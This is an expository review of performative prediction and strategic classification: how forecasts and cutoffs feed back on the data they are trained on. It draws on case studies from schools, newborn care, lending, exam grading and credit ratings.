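Raising c from 0 to 1.0 moves the forecast by 0.08, and raising c to 1.1 moves the forecast by another 0.89. Removing the bad news entirely, by setting c back to 0, lowers the forecast only to 0.98. To return to 0.02, the forecaster needs good news almost exactly as strong as the bad news that caused the change.

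The range of c in which both outcomes are possible widens with the steepness k. The tipping points lie at c = ±0.16 for k = 5 and at c = ±2.61 for k = 12. When k is 4 or less, there are no tipping points, and the forecast follows c back and forth along a single path. Hysteresis appears only when k is above 4, which is also the limit of the classical guarantee for this family of curves.

### How a steep response still differs from a jump

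Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists whenever the distribution map has a finite sensitivity, the loss is convex and continuous, and the parameters lie in a closed and bounded range. The response can therefore have any finite steepness, and ρ does not have to be below 1. For example, the self-negating curve crosses the diagonal at ½ whether k is 8 or 8,000.

Small updates can reach this crossing where full retraining misses it, as with the lender's self-negating forecast. A gradient step of size η brings a nearby forecast closer whenever η is below 1/(1 + k/4), which is about 0.33 at k = 8 but only 0.01 at k = 400. At a jump, no fixed step size makes the forecast converge, but a small one reduces the error. With η = 0.1, the traffic service's forecast would end up alternating between 0.44 and 0.56, with a squared error of 0.31 instead of 1.

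Tipping also takes longer on a steep curve than at a jump. With a single jump, the change is complete one round after the threshold falls below the current forecast. On the logistic curve with k = 8, suppose the news worsens to c = 1.2, slightly past the tipping point. Starting from 0.02, the forecast takes ten rounds to reach 0.31, then only three more to reach 0.92. It moves little in the early rounds because the curve runs very close to the diagonal near where the stable point used to be. Someone watching the first eight rounds would probably see a mild upward trend and expect it to continue.

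### Chaos from overreaction

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, show that retraining can also become chaotic when the response is linear and has no jump. Several learners predict the same outcome, as hedge funds might predict the same price, and each learner's model pushes the outcome down in proportion to that learner's influence. Here Λ denotes the sum of the learners' influences. Piliouras and Yu write it as L, which could be confused with the sensitivity.

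Each learner's model is a list of positive weights that add up to 1, one for each feature. The learners use a method called exponentiated gradient. In each round, a learner multiplies every weight by e^(−η × gradient) and then rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1. With two features the model comes down to one weight p, and if all learners start from the same model, the update is

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) − α(p − β).

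Here β is the stable weight, and α, which determines how strongly the learners correct their error, is proportional to η(1 + Λ). They correct in the right direction, but α grows with their combined influence, so a learner with a fixed step size overcorrects when that influence is large.

Piliouras and Yu prove that, for any given set of influences and under some technical conditions, sufficiently small steps bring every learner to the stable model, which in this setting is also optimal. They also prove that, for any fixed step size shared by all learners, the two-feature system is chaotic when total influence is high enough. Adding learners can therefore make the system chaotic, however small that step size is. The same result holds for a single learner with enough influence.

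Chaos, in Li and Yorke's sense, means that there is an uncountable set of starting models for which the sequences from any two come arbitrarily close again and again, but also keep separating. The system also has cycles of every length. Piliouras and Yu prove this by showing that a cycle of length three exists, which for a continuous map on an interval implies all the rest. The theorem doesn't show how common such starting models are, because an uncountable set can have zero total length.

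Their simulation suggests that the irregular behaviour is easy to find. With Λ = 14 and η = 0.05, α is 15 and the stable weight is 0.7. From a start of 0.2, the formula gives

0.20, 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96, 0.34, 0.99, 0.59.

The irregularity persisted when noisy estimates from samples replaced the exact gradient. Near the stable weight, errors shrink only if αβ(1 − β) is below 2. In this simulation, that requires a step size η below about 0.032, so cutting η by a little over a third would be enough for nearby models to converge to the stable weight again.

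The cause here is overreaction, which a smaller step can remedy. No step size removes a jump, because it is a property of the population. Still, overreaction and a jump can produce the same pattern. A single learner that fully retrained on this simulated problem would replace p with 0.7 + 14(0.7 − p), cut off at 0 and 1. Starting from 0.2, it would produce 1, 0, 1, 0, the same alternation as the traffic forecast, even though the response is linear.

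### A cutoff for students at risk

Several recent papers argue that jumps are common because so many decisions use a cutoff. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a cutoff can break the sensitivity condition and that researchers have rarely studied this setting. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls the classical restrictions "patently false in practice" and states that the distribution map is discontinuous whenever people act on a thresholded prediction. Its evidence includes a study of schools and one of newborns.

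*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluates Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System. Starting in 2012, the state used the system to estimate each middle-school student's probability of graduating from high school on time. The state then added and subtracted a margin of about 0.03 and compared the resulting range with a cutoff of 0.785. It labeled students high-risk if their whole range fell below the cutoff, moderate-risk if the range contained the cutoff, and low-risk otherwise. It advised schools to help high-risk students first but did not require them to.

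If the help works, labeling a student high-risk should make the label less accurate. To test this, the researchers compared students just above and just below each boundary, who were nearly identical except for their label. Their regression discontinuity design fitted a line to the outcomes on each side and measured the gap between the lines at the boundary. They included only students within 0.01 of the boundary, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

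| Change of label | Estimated effect on on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | p-value | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 0.17 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 0.38 | 2,746 |

Both estimates are in the expected direction, but both are compatible with no effect. A second test, of whether the scores helped to predict graduation beyond the features used to compute them, was also inconclusive. The version published in 2025 keeps the caveat. The state took the system's data offline in October 2023 and, according to Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, is evaluating its future.

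Later theory papers describe this result much more confidently. In their paper on online algorithms, Farina and Perdomo write that the study shows a discontinuous jump in the likelihood of graduation, and they give a formula in which students above the cutoff are far less likely to graduate than students below it. Across all students the opposite is true, with nearly 97% of low-risk students graduating on time, compared with fewer than 70% of high-risk students. The formula makes sense only for students right at the cutoff, where the estimated gap is about 5 points and uncertain.

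Even a definite gap would not show that the distribution map jumps. The study measures how one student's prospects change when their score crosses the cutoff. A slight change to the model moves only the few students near a boundary across it, as with the lender's cutoff when scores are widely spread.

The study's figures give a rough estimate of the sensitivity to a uniform shift in the scores. Suppose the state had lowered every score by 0.01. About half the students in the table, some 2,300, would have moved up a risk category. Using the point estimates, about 75 more students would have graduated on time, out of roughly 215,000 in the four cohorts. That is a 0.035 percentage point change in the graduation rate for a one-percentage-point change in the scores, or a sensitivity of about 0.035. Even the upper ends of both confidence intervals give only about 0.1. The calculation assumes that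 schools could have helped the extra students as effectively as the others, but the result is far enough below 1 that the classical theory could probably cover the cutoff's effect, if it had any.

Any effect of a label on graduation would also have taken about five years to reach the training data. The state trained new models every year, but only on students whose graduation outcomes it already knew. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

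Perdomo, Britton and colleagues recommend instead predicting dropout from the characteristics of schools and districts alone, which they find would target help about as well. This could produce a real jump, because students in the same environment would share the same score and a tiny change in the model could move a whole district across the cutoff.

### A cutoff for newborns

The medical evidence for an effect at a cutoff is stronger. Doctors classify babies who weigh less than 1,500 grams as having very low birth weight, and US guidelines recommend intensive care for all of them. Chyn, Gold and Hastings (2019), in *The Returns to Early-life Interventions for Very Low Birth Weight Children*, compared children born in Rhode Island just below and just above this weight, using 2,726 births between 1,300 and 1,700 grams. Babies just below the cutoff spent 3.4 more days in intensive care. The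 later differences were large:

- Their test scores in grades 3 to 8 were 0.34 standard deviations higher, with a standard error of 0.13.
- They were 17.1 percentage points more likely to enrol in college by age 22, with a standard error of 6.7 points. This estimate uses 416 people.
- Social programmes had spent $66,997 less on them by age 14, with a standard error of $33,622.

All three differences are statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for college enrolment is about 4 to 30 points, and for spending it is about $1,000 to $133,000. When the researchers varied the statistical model and the range of birth weights, the estimates stayed similar in size but sometimes lost significance. Bharadwaj, Løken and Neilson (2013), in *Early Life Health Interventions and Academic Achievement*, found lower mortality and higher test scores at a birth-weight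 cutoff in Chile and Norway, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Their test-score effects were smaller, at 0.13 and 0.22 standard deviations.

Rounded birth weights can bias this method. Hospitals often round, so recorded weights cluster at multiples of 100 grams and at whole ounces. If rounding is more common for babies who would fare worse anyway, the cluster at exactly 1,500 grams makes babies just below it look better off. Waddell and co-authors argued that this had inflated an earlier American estimate of the effect on infant mortality, and that the true effect appeared to be zero. To address this, Chyn and colleagues excluded births within three grams of the cutoff. They also looked for similar differences at every multiple of 100 grams from 1,600 to 3,000 and found no consistent pattern. These checks make rounding an unlikely explanation for their main results, though their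 sample is too small to rule it out.

The newborn study involves no predictive model and no retraining. Doctors apply a fixed cutoff to a measured weight, and babies don't change their weight in response. The study is good evidence that a cutoff can cause a lasting difference between nearly identical people, but not that any deployed model's distribution map jumps. It does show how a map could jump, because rounding leaves many babies recorded at exactly 1,500 grams. If doctors changed the rule from "under 1,500 grams" to "1,500 grams or under", all of those babies would qualify for the extra care at once.

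## Applicants who adjust to a cutoff

Loan applicants can often raise their scores, for example by paying down a credit card before they apply. Researchers call this *strategic classification*, in which people spend money or effort to change their features and get a better decision from a classifier. Most of the literature models applicants in the same way. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) call this the standard model and argue that it is a poor guide to what happens at a cutoff.

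In the standard model, every applicant knows the classifier exactly. Acceptance brings a fixed reward r, and rejection brings nothing. Changing features from x to x′ costs c(x, x′), which is zero for no change and grows with the distance. Each applicant chooses the x′ that maximises

r·f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f(x′) is 1 if the classifier accepts x′ and 0 if it doesn't. Going past the cutoff costs more and earns nothing extra, while stopping short costs something and earns nothing. So a rejected applicant either moves exactly to the cutoff, if that costs no more than r, or doesn't move at all.

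Suppose a lender's applicants have original scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each applicant's percentage chance of repaying equals their original score. Raising a score by one point costs a twentieth of what the loan is worth, so nobody raises theirs by more than 20 points, and doing so doesn't change their chance of repaying. If the lender sets a cutoff of 60, everyone between 40 and 60 raises their score to exactly 60. A fifth of all applicants then have the same score, and nobody scores between 40 and 60.

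Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that this pattern is general (their Proposition 1). If the original features have a continuous distribution, applicants who follow the standard model either leave it unchanged or create a point mass, a sizeable share of people exactly on the decision boundary. By the same argument, a region just below the boundary empties. Two common refinements of the model don't change this much. If changing features is harder for some applicants than for others, different people move, but still exactly to the cutoff. If applicants settle for a nearly best response, some overshoot, but nobody stops short, so the gap remains. According to Jagadeesan and colleagues, real distributions of credit scores and restaurant ratings show no such break.

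### When some applicants never adjust

The lender now retrains, each time choosing the cutoff that would have made the fewest mistakes on the latest data. A mistake is lending to someone who defaults or refusing someone who would have repaid. This way of counting mistakes is called the *zero-one loss*. If no applicants adjusted, the best cutoff would be 50.

If everybody adjusts, 60 is stable. The crowd at 60 came from scores between 40 and 60, so half of them will repay, and the lender gains nothing by rejecting them. Lowering the cutoff slightly changes nothing either, because the band below it is empty. Every cutoff from 60 up is *locally stable*, which means that no small change would reduce mistakes on the data that the cutoff produces. (The formal definition also admits points where the error curve is flat.)

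Proposition 2 of the same paper concerns a mixed population, in which a randomly chosen share p of applicants never adjust. If p is strictly between 0 and 1, no locally stable cutoff exists:

- At any cutoff above 50, the only people just below it are applicants who never adjust, and more than half of them would repay. The lender gains by lowering the cutoff slightly to admit them.
- At any cutoff of 50 or below, most of the crowd sitting on the cutoff would default. The lender gains by raising the cutoff just past them.

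Retraining then oscillates between 50 and a higher threshold τ(p). The proof shows that the two halves of the cycle look very different. From 50, the lender raises the cutoff just past the crowd, the crowd follows, and the lender raises it again. This slow climb continues until the lender would gain more by admitting the non-adjusters between 50 and the cutoff than by rejecting the crowd, and then the cutoff falls back to 50 in one step. For this lender, the turning point is

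τ(p) = 50 + 20√(1 − p)/(1 + √(1 − p)),

which is 59.7 if a tenth of applicants never adjust and 58.3 if half never do. A lender that uses whole-number cutoffs and faces a tenth who never adjust would go through 50, 51, 52 and so on up to 60, and then start again from 50.

Jagadeesan and colleagues simulated 100,000 people, half of them qualified. Each person had a feature drawn from a normal distribution centred on 1 for the qualified and 0 for the unqualified. Retraining converged when everyone adjusted, but it oscillated substantially even when p, the share of people who did not adjust, was very close to 0.

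A tiny expected gain can prompt this large fall. At a cutoff of 60 with p = 10%, the example lender makes mistakes on 26.0% of applicants and estimates from its data that a cutoff of 50 would reduce this to 25.9%. Once it lowers the cutoff, adjusters from as low as 30 climb to 50, and mistakes rise to 28.6%. With p = 1%, the expected gain is only one fewer mistake per 10,000 applicants. A lender that changed its cutoff only for a clear improvement would stay at 60, so for small p the oscillation depends on the lender pursuing even tiny gains.

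### Why a finite sensitivity is not enough

The point mass is a break in the distribution of scores, which is different from a jump in the distribution map. If the lender raises its cutoff from 60 to 61, the crowd moves up by a point, applicants between 40 and 41 give up, and applicants between 60 and 61 start to climb. The earth mover's distance between the old and new distributions is only about 0.4 points, so the sensitivity is finite, at about 0.4. (In total variation the change is large, because a fifth of the population moves to a new score.)

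The instability comes from the loss, which counts mistakes. Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem requires a smooth and strongly convex loss, and this one is neither. Moving the cutoff just past the crowd changes the decision for a fifth of applicants. Two distant cutoffs can produce almost the same number of mistakes, so a slight shift in the data can move the best cutoff from one to the other. Jagadeesan and colleagues use a population like this one, with evenly spread features and a constant cost per point, to show that a finite sensitivity does not guarantee a stable classifier.

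They also show that best-responding applicants can make the sensitivity infinite without any jump. Suppose original features are spread evenly from 0 to 1, acceptance is worth 1, and moving from x to x′ costs |x² − x′²|. At a cutoff of 1, moving costs no applicant more than acceptance is worth, so everyone moves. At 1.01, the 14% with the lowest features give up, and at 1.0001 about 1.4% do. The share that gives up shrinks to zero as the cutoff approaches 1, but only as the square root of the change in the cutoff, so no finite L bounds the ratio of that share to the change.

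### Applicants who misjudge the cutoff

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose *noisy response* as a repair. Each applicant perceives the cutoff as θ + η, where η is a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and responds optimally to that perceived cutoff. Some overshoot, some fall short, and some wrongly conclude that the cutoff is out of reach. Because the error is added to the perceived cutoff and not to the final score, nobody puts more into raising their score than acceptance is worth to them.

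The crowd now spreads out around the cutoff, which removes the point mass and fills the gap. The sensitivity of the distribution map is finite even in total variation, and is at most 1/(2σ). With σ = 5 points, for example, raising the cutoff by one point changes the probability of any event by at most 10 percentage points.

Noisy response also satisfies a condition that Jagadeesan and colleagues call *aggregate smoothness*. The condition concerns the error that a cutoff θ′ would make on the data that cutoff θ produces. The slope of this error with respect to θ′ must exist and change continuously with both cutoffs. Any response that satisfies the condition has a locally stable point. The proof uses one small gradient step, which maps a closed, bounded, convex set of models continuously to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some model unchanged. Under a mild assumption on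 the original data, the condition still holds when people who never adjust are added.

The theorem does not show that gradient steps approach this point, and it does not cover full retraining, which can move from a locally stable point to a distant cutoff with fewer mistakes. The table shows the example lender's results in four populations when its cutoff starts at 50. When applicants adjust exactly, the lender moves its cutoff in whole points.

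| Population | Locally stable cutoffs | Full retraining from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone adjusts exactly | 60 and above | Climbs to 60 and stays |
| 10% never adjust, the rest adjust exactly | None | Climbs to 60, falls to 50, repeats |
| Everyone adjusts, with σ = 5 points | 57.6 | 55.2, 57.0, 57.5, then settles at 57.6 |
| 50% never adjust, the rest adjust with σ = 1 point | 58.4 | Climbs to about 58, falls to 50, repeats |

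In the last population, a cutoff of 58.4 is locally stable, but full retraining never settles there. Near 58.4 no small change helps, but dropping to 50 looks worthwhile because it would admit enough non-adjusters who repay. Small gradient steps from 50 would reach 58.4. In simulations by Jagadeesan and colleagues, noisy response reduced the large oscillations. They add that the classical convergence results apply to smooth, strongly convex losses. However, those results still need ρ below 1, and the bound on the sensitivity grows as the errors shrink.

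### The burden on qualified applicants

A lender that anticipates adjustment can do better than one that only retrains. If everyone adjusts exactly, it should set the cutoff at 70, because the people who can reach 70 are those who started at 50 or above. This cutoff is performatively optimal, but it forces many good borrowers to adjust to reach it. *Social burden*, a measure from earlier work by Milli and co-authors, is the average cost to a qualified person of reaching the cutoff. In the example, a cutoff of 70 gives a social burden of 57% of the value of a loan, compared with 21% for a cutoff of 50.

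Jagadeesan and colleagues compare the standard model with all others in which no applicant makes a change that costs more than acceptance is worth, and lowering the cutoff never causes an accepted applicant to be rejected. Under mild assumptions, the standard model implies the highest optimal cutoff and therefore the greatest social burden. Noisy response is one of the other models, and it gives a strictly lower burden than the standard model when the cost of a change equals the distance moved.

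Most of that reduction can come from applicants who try to reach the cutoff and fail. Jagadeesan and colleagues describe the standard model as the limit of noisy response when σ goes to zero. The distribution of scores does approach that limit, gathering more and more closely around the cutoff, but the lender's decisions do not. However small the errors, half of those trying to reach the cutoff aim too low, and the lender rejects them. With very small errors, the example lender's optimal cutoff is therefore 60 instead of 70, and the burden is 36% of a loan's value. Social burden counts only the cheapest way to reach the cutoff, so it leaves out whatever people waste by falling short.

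They defend the new model partly on moral grounds, arguing that a decision-maker should not pick the plausible model of behaviour that harms the population most. Whether people respond as the new model assumes is an empirical question.

### Phone users in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) ran a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. Their app imitated digital-credit apps, which decide whether to lend based on how applicants use their phones. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the app paid people up to 1,000 shillings for using their phones as, for example, a high earner would.

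The researchers first paid for single behaviours, at randomly assigned rates, to find out how easily people could change each one. Paying one more US cent per text led to about 25 more texts a week, while paying one more cent per person called in working hours led to only about 0.5 more people called. People also differed in how easily they could game the system, with those at the 90th percentile finding it 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th. These differences damage prediction, because if everyone gamed equally well, all scores would shift by the same amount and remain just as informative.

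Björkegren and colleagues then built scoring rules that anticipate gaming. In their model the cost of changing behaviour grows with the square of the change, and a person's best response is

x* = x + C⁻¹β,

where β lists the weights in the scoring rule and C describes that person's costs. Disclosing the rule reduced the predictive performance of standard rules by 23% on average, but that of the new rules by only about 8%. The predictions were weak to begin with. For income, a rule with three behaviours explained less than 2% of the variation among people it had not been fitted to.

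This experiment had no cutoff, so it cannot test for a point mass. The reward rose in proportion to the predicted score, so even a perfectly informed participant would have made a gradual change. Participants had no decision boundary to overshoot or undershoot, although Jagadeesan and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people do both. The experiment does support the more general claim that people respond imprecisely. As Jagadeesan and colleagues note, participants who knew the weights tended to change in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts, and those who didn't often changed in the wrong direction.

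Björkegren and colleagues also simulated retraining, in a case they chose to show how standard methods can fail. The most predictive behaviour was also the easiest to fake, and an ordinary regression's squared error rose from 0.27 to 3,961 once people responded. Retraining on only the latest round produced rules that alternated between a high and a low weight on that behaviour. Retraining on all past rounds reduced the error to 4.4 after three rounds and to 1.96 after a thousand, close to the 1.94 for the rule that accounted for gaming in advance. Each person's response in this simulation is proportional to the weights, so the alternation is another case of overreaction without a jump.

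### Exam graders in New York

New York students who entered high school before the fall of 2005 needed at least 55 out of 100 on exit exams in each of five core subjects to earn a basic diploma, and the state raised that requirement for later cohorts. A more prestigious diploma required at least 65 in all five. Teachers at the students' own schools graded the exams. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) found sharp breaks in the distribution of scores at both cutoffs. It estimated that between 2004 and 2010 teachers inflated more than 40% of the core-subject scores that would have fallen just below a cutoff, or about 6% of all tests. Manipulation fell by about 80% in 2011, when the state told schools to stop re-scoring exams that had just missed a cutoff, and disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the grading.

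The teachers came close to the standard model's assumptions, because they knew the cutoff and could set the score. Even so, the band below the cutoff did not empty. Teachers left a little under 60% of marginal scores unchanged, which looks more like the mixed population of Proposition 2. They inflated 24% of marginal scores at the 10th-percentile school and almost 60% at the 90th-percentile school. Dee and colleagues conclude that wanting to help students was an important motive, since school accountability and performance pay explained little. The data can't show whether retraining would oscillate, because the state did not refit the cutoffs to each year's scores.

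Jagadeesan and colleagues read the smooth distribution after the reform as evidence that the standard model does not describe students. But only graders had the charts that convert answers into final scores, so students could not have followed the model by aiming for exactly 65. The smooth distribution is therefore compatible with noisy response, and also with students ignoring the cutoffs.

In both models, moving to the cutoff changes a person's features but not their true outcome. This was not true of the New York exams, where an inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points. It also lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by 9.8 points, apparently because some students moved on without having learned the basics.

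### Effort with an uncertain result

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, model applicants who, like these students, cannot choose their exact score. An applicant can do nothing, game the score, or improve. Gaming and improving each add a random number of points. Improving is harder but tends to add more points, and it makes the applicant qualified. They find that a firm anticipating these choices sets a stricter cutoff, which encourages improvement over gaming.

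Suppose the only available action adds between 0 and 20 points, all equally likely, and costs a quarter of what acceptance is worth. Applicants act if their chance of success is at least 25%, so those up to 15 points below the cutoff act. Their final scores spread out and form no point mass. But applicants just above the cutoff have no reason to act and keep their original scores, so the density of scores still jumps at the cutoff, from 0.75 to 1.75 times its original level, and aggregate smoothness fails.

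### Applicants who affect one another

All the models so far treat each applicant's choice as independent of everyone else's. In reality, if many applicants inflate the same feature, the lender may start to audit it. Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, add a term for the harm that applicants cause one another, and they look for a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own features. They guarantee a unique equilibrium under three conditions:

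- The cost of changing features is α times the squared distance moved.
- Harm is symmetric between any two applicants: each suffers as much from the other as the other suffers from them.
- The total harm to each applicant is a smooth and convex function of everyone's reported features.

They can relax the first and third conditions, as long as all costs and harms together form a smooth, strictly convex function. In their model of audit risk, where harm grows with how much both applicants manipulate, this holds if the strength of the harm, β, is below α. In their model of congestion, where applicants compete for the same resource, it holds if β is below α/√2. The equilibrium then also has finite sensitivity to the classifier's weights.

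These results also assume that an applicant's reward is proportional to their score. With a cutoff, the reward is all or nothing, and the equilibrium can fail to be unique even with two applicants. Suppose an applicant gains 1 from acceptance, loses 0.6 by moving to reach the cutoff, and loses another 0.5 to an audit if both applicants move. An applicant then gains 0.4 overall by moving alone but loses 0.1 by moving when the other does. In equilibrium, exactly one applicant moves, and it can be either one. The same cutoff can therefore produce two different datasets, so the distribution map is not well defined without a rule for which applicant moves.

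## Credit scores, ratings and loan cutoffs

Credit markets have well-documented thresholds, but much of the evidence is about how lenders, investors and rival banks respond to a score rather than how borrowers do.

### The 620 cutoff in US mortgages

The FICO score, developed by Fair Isaac, ranks US borrowers from 300 to 850 by their risk of credit trouble in the next two years. It uses a person's credit history but not their income or assets. In 1995 Freddie Mac, one of two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, told lenders that applicants scoring above 660 needed only a basic review, those between 620 and 660 a fuller one, and those below 620 a particularly detailed one. Fannie Mae, the other company, issued similar tiers.

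Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, compared loans to borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620. They used more than a million subprime home loans from 2001 to 2006 that lenders had bundled and sold to investors, a practice called securitisation. Among borrowers who documented little about their finances, there were about 110% more loans just above 620 than just below. The borrowers just above the cutoff defaulted 10–25% more often within two years, although their higher scores should have made them slightly safer. The average default rate was about 5%. Interest rates and down payments were similar on both sides.

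These figures imply a larger difference for the extra borrowers. They defaulted roughly 20–50% more often than borrowers who passed the stricter review below 620, assuming everyone who passed that review would also have got a loan with a score above 620.

Keys and colleagues blame securitisation. In their account, investors were more willing to buy loans with scores of 620 or more, so lenders expected to pass on the risk of default and had less reason to investigate what the score left out, such as how secure a borrower's job was. Data on fully documented loans give this account some support. The number of these loans roughly doubled at a different cutoff, 600, but their default rate did not change noticeably there, perhaps because lenders had less left to discover.

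### Competing explanations of the jump

The number of loans sold equals the number of loans made times the share sold, so it can double because lenders approve more people, even if each loan is no easier to sell. Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, separated changes in lending from changes in the share sold by using data that also include loans lenders kept. The table shows their estimates for 2003–2007, in percentage points. Conforming loans are small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, and jumbo loans are too large.

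| Loans and cutoff | Change in default rate | Change in share sold |
|---|---|---|
| Conforming, 620 | +3.3 | −0.6 |
| Conforming, 660 | +2.1 | −0.2 |
| Jumbo, 620 | +3.4 | +2.0 |
| Jumbo, 660 | +3.2 | No significant change |

The chance of selling a loan barely changed at the cutoffs, but defaults rose at all of them. Bubb and Kaufman conclude that lenders were following the review tiers directly. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required lenders to use the tiers and built them into the underwriting software that most lenders ran.

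They also explain why a sensible lender might use a cutoff. Suppose an investigation costs a share c of the loan and catches a future defaulter with probability s. An applicant with repayment probability x would default with probability 1 − x, and a default loses the whole loan. Investigating is then worthwhile if s(1 − x) is greater than c, that is, when x is below 1 − c/s. Because the cost is fixed, the lender goes from a full investigation to none at a single score.

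This model gets the direction of both changes right but not their sizes. With c = 1% and s = 50%, the lender investigates everyone whose chance of repaying is below 98%. Just below that cutoff it rejects 1% of applicants, so the number of loans rises by only about 1% there, while the default rate doubles from 1% to 2%. In the data, the number of loans roughly doubles, and defaults among conforming loans rise by about a seventh from 23.2%. Real reviews probably also turn away many people who would have repaid.

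Keys and colleagues had anticipated the objection that lenders might use 620 for their own reasons. They studied Georgia and New Jersey, where new laws against predatory lending made investors reluctant to buy loans. The jump in the number of loans at 620 shrank by about 95% while the laws were in force and returned soon after the states relaxed them. Bubb and Kaufman reply that the laws also restricted risky lending directly, so defaults would have changed anyway. They estimate that the laws had no effect on the share of loans sold.

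In a later paper, *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), Keys, Seru and Vig used data that include loans banks kept. They found an effect of securitisation on poorly documented subprime loans, through both the share sold and the time taken to sell them. Bubb and Kaufman object to singling out these loans, because how much documentation a lender demands is itself part of its screening. Bubb and Kaufman also found that lenders were still using the cutoffs in 2008 and 2009, when private investors had stopped buying mortgages. This evidence favours their account of where the cutoff came from, though it doesn't rule out an additional effect of securitisation on the riskiest loans.

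### Telling lenders' jumps from borrowers' jumps

In both accounts, lenders caused the jump. If borrowers had caused it, scores across the whole population would bunch at 620. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that the distribution looks continuous in a 2003 dataset, and Keys and colleagues show a similarly smooth curve for 2004. The jump appears only among people who received loans.

Keys and colleagues made two further checks for manipulation. According to Fair Isaac, raising a score takes three to six months, but in Georgia and New Jersey the change in defaults at 620 appeared among loans made within six months after the laws were relaxed. If borrowers had raised their scores temporarily to reach 620, those just above it should have been more likely than those just below to see their scores fall soon after getting the loan, but in another dataset they were no more likely to.

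The smooth distribution is weaker evidence about how applicants would respond to a strict cutoff. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also bought loans from borrowers who scored below 620, so reaching 620 brought a lighter review rather than a guaranteed loan. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that lenders may use different cutoffs and consider more than the score.

Like Wisconsin's cutoff for students, the step at 620 does not by itself make the distribution map jump, but it could destabilise a lender that retrained on its own loans. Suppose the lender predicted default from the score alone, without recording which applications it had investigated. Borrowers at 620 would look riskier than those at 619, so the lender would start investigating the 620s and stop investigating the 619s. The next year's data would reverse the ranking. The response is self-negating, like drivers' response to a traffic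 forecast. Mortgage lenders avoided this cycle because they kept the cutoff fixed.

Rajan, Seru and Vig, in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, document a more gradual change of this kind. They show that as subprime lenders sold more of their loans between 1997 and 2006, the interest rates they charged depended increasingly on recorded information such as credit scores. A default model fitted when lenders sold few loans failed as they sold more, because the change in how lenders used the recorded information had altered what it predicted.

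### Credit ratings written into contracts

Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade companies by their risk of default. Many loan contracts contain a *rating trigger*, a clause that requires the company to pay more interest, provide collateral or repay early if its rating falls below a set grade. A downgrade can therefore make the default it predicts more likely. In a 2002 Moody's survey, 87.5% of firms reported having rating triggers.

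Suppose a company earns $6 million a year before interest. It owes $5 million in interest with a high rating and $8 million with a low one. Either rating would prove correct, because the company can pay if the agency rates it highly and can't if the agency rates it poorly. The same is true for any earnings from $5 million up to $8 million. But if earnings slip from $5.1 million to $4.9 million, only the low rating is accurate, and the company can go straight from a high rating to default, a pattern known as a credit cliff.

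Manso (2011), in *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*, develops this idea for a company whose cash flow varies randomly over time. With two ratings, the model has two decisions:

- Shareholders choose a default threshold. They pay the interest while cash flow is above it and walk away when cash flow falls to it.
- The agency chooses a downgrade line, the cash flow at which the probability of default within a given period reaches a set level.

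If the agency raises its downgrade line, the company pays the higher interest rate more of the time, so shareholders default sooner and the default threshold rises. A higher default threshold makes default more likely at any given cash flow, so an accurate agency has to raise its downgrade line. Because raising either one leads the other to rise, at least one equilibrium exists, as with a self-fulfilling forecast, even though interest payments jump at each grade.

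To find an equilibrium, Manso alternates between the two decisions, which amounts to the agency retraining on the company's latest behaviour. In one of his examples, shocks to cash flow are permanent. Cash flow grows by 2% a year on average with a volatility of 25%, the discount rate is 6%, and after-tax interest is 1 with the high rating and 1.5 with the low one. The agency downgrades the company when its probability of default reaches 2%. Over a one-year horizon, this puts the downgrade line at about 1.81 times the default threshold. The table shows the default threshold in each round, starting from an agency that never downgrades and from one that always gives the low rating.

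| Default threshold after | Agency never downgrades at first | Agency always rates low at first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Round 1 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Round 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Round 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Both sequences reach the same equilibrium, so a rating trigger does not always create a credit cliff. A second example, in which cash flow tends to return to a long-run average, has three equilibria. A lenient start leads to the one with the fewest defaults, which Manso calls soft, and a harsh start leads to the one with the most, which he calls tough. If bankruptcy destroys a fifth of the company's value, expected bankruptcy losses are close to zero in the soft equilibrium and about 10% of that value in the tough one.

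Ratings are equally accurate in every equilibrium, so an agency that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the soft one. Standard & Poor's struggled with this circularity in 2001, writing that "to lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". Manso suggests that agencies should receive a small fee from each company for as long as it survives. This would give them a reason to choose the soft equilibrium, although critics of the industry see such fees as a source of bias. Manso also warns against automatically downgrading companies that could not survive their own triggers, since such a company can still be safe at its current rating.

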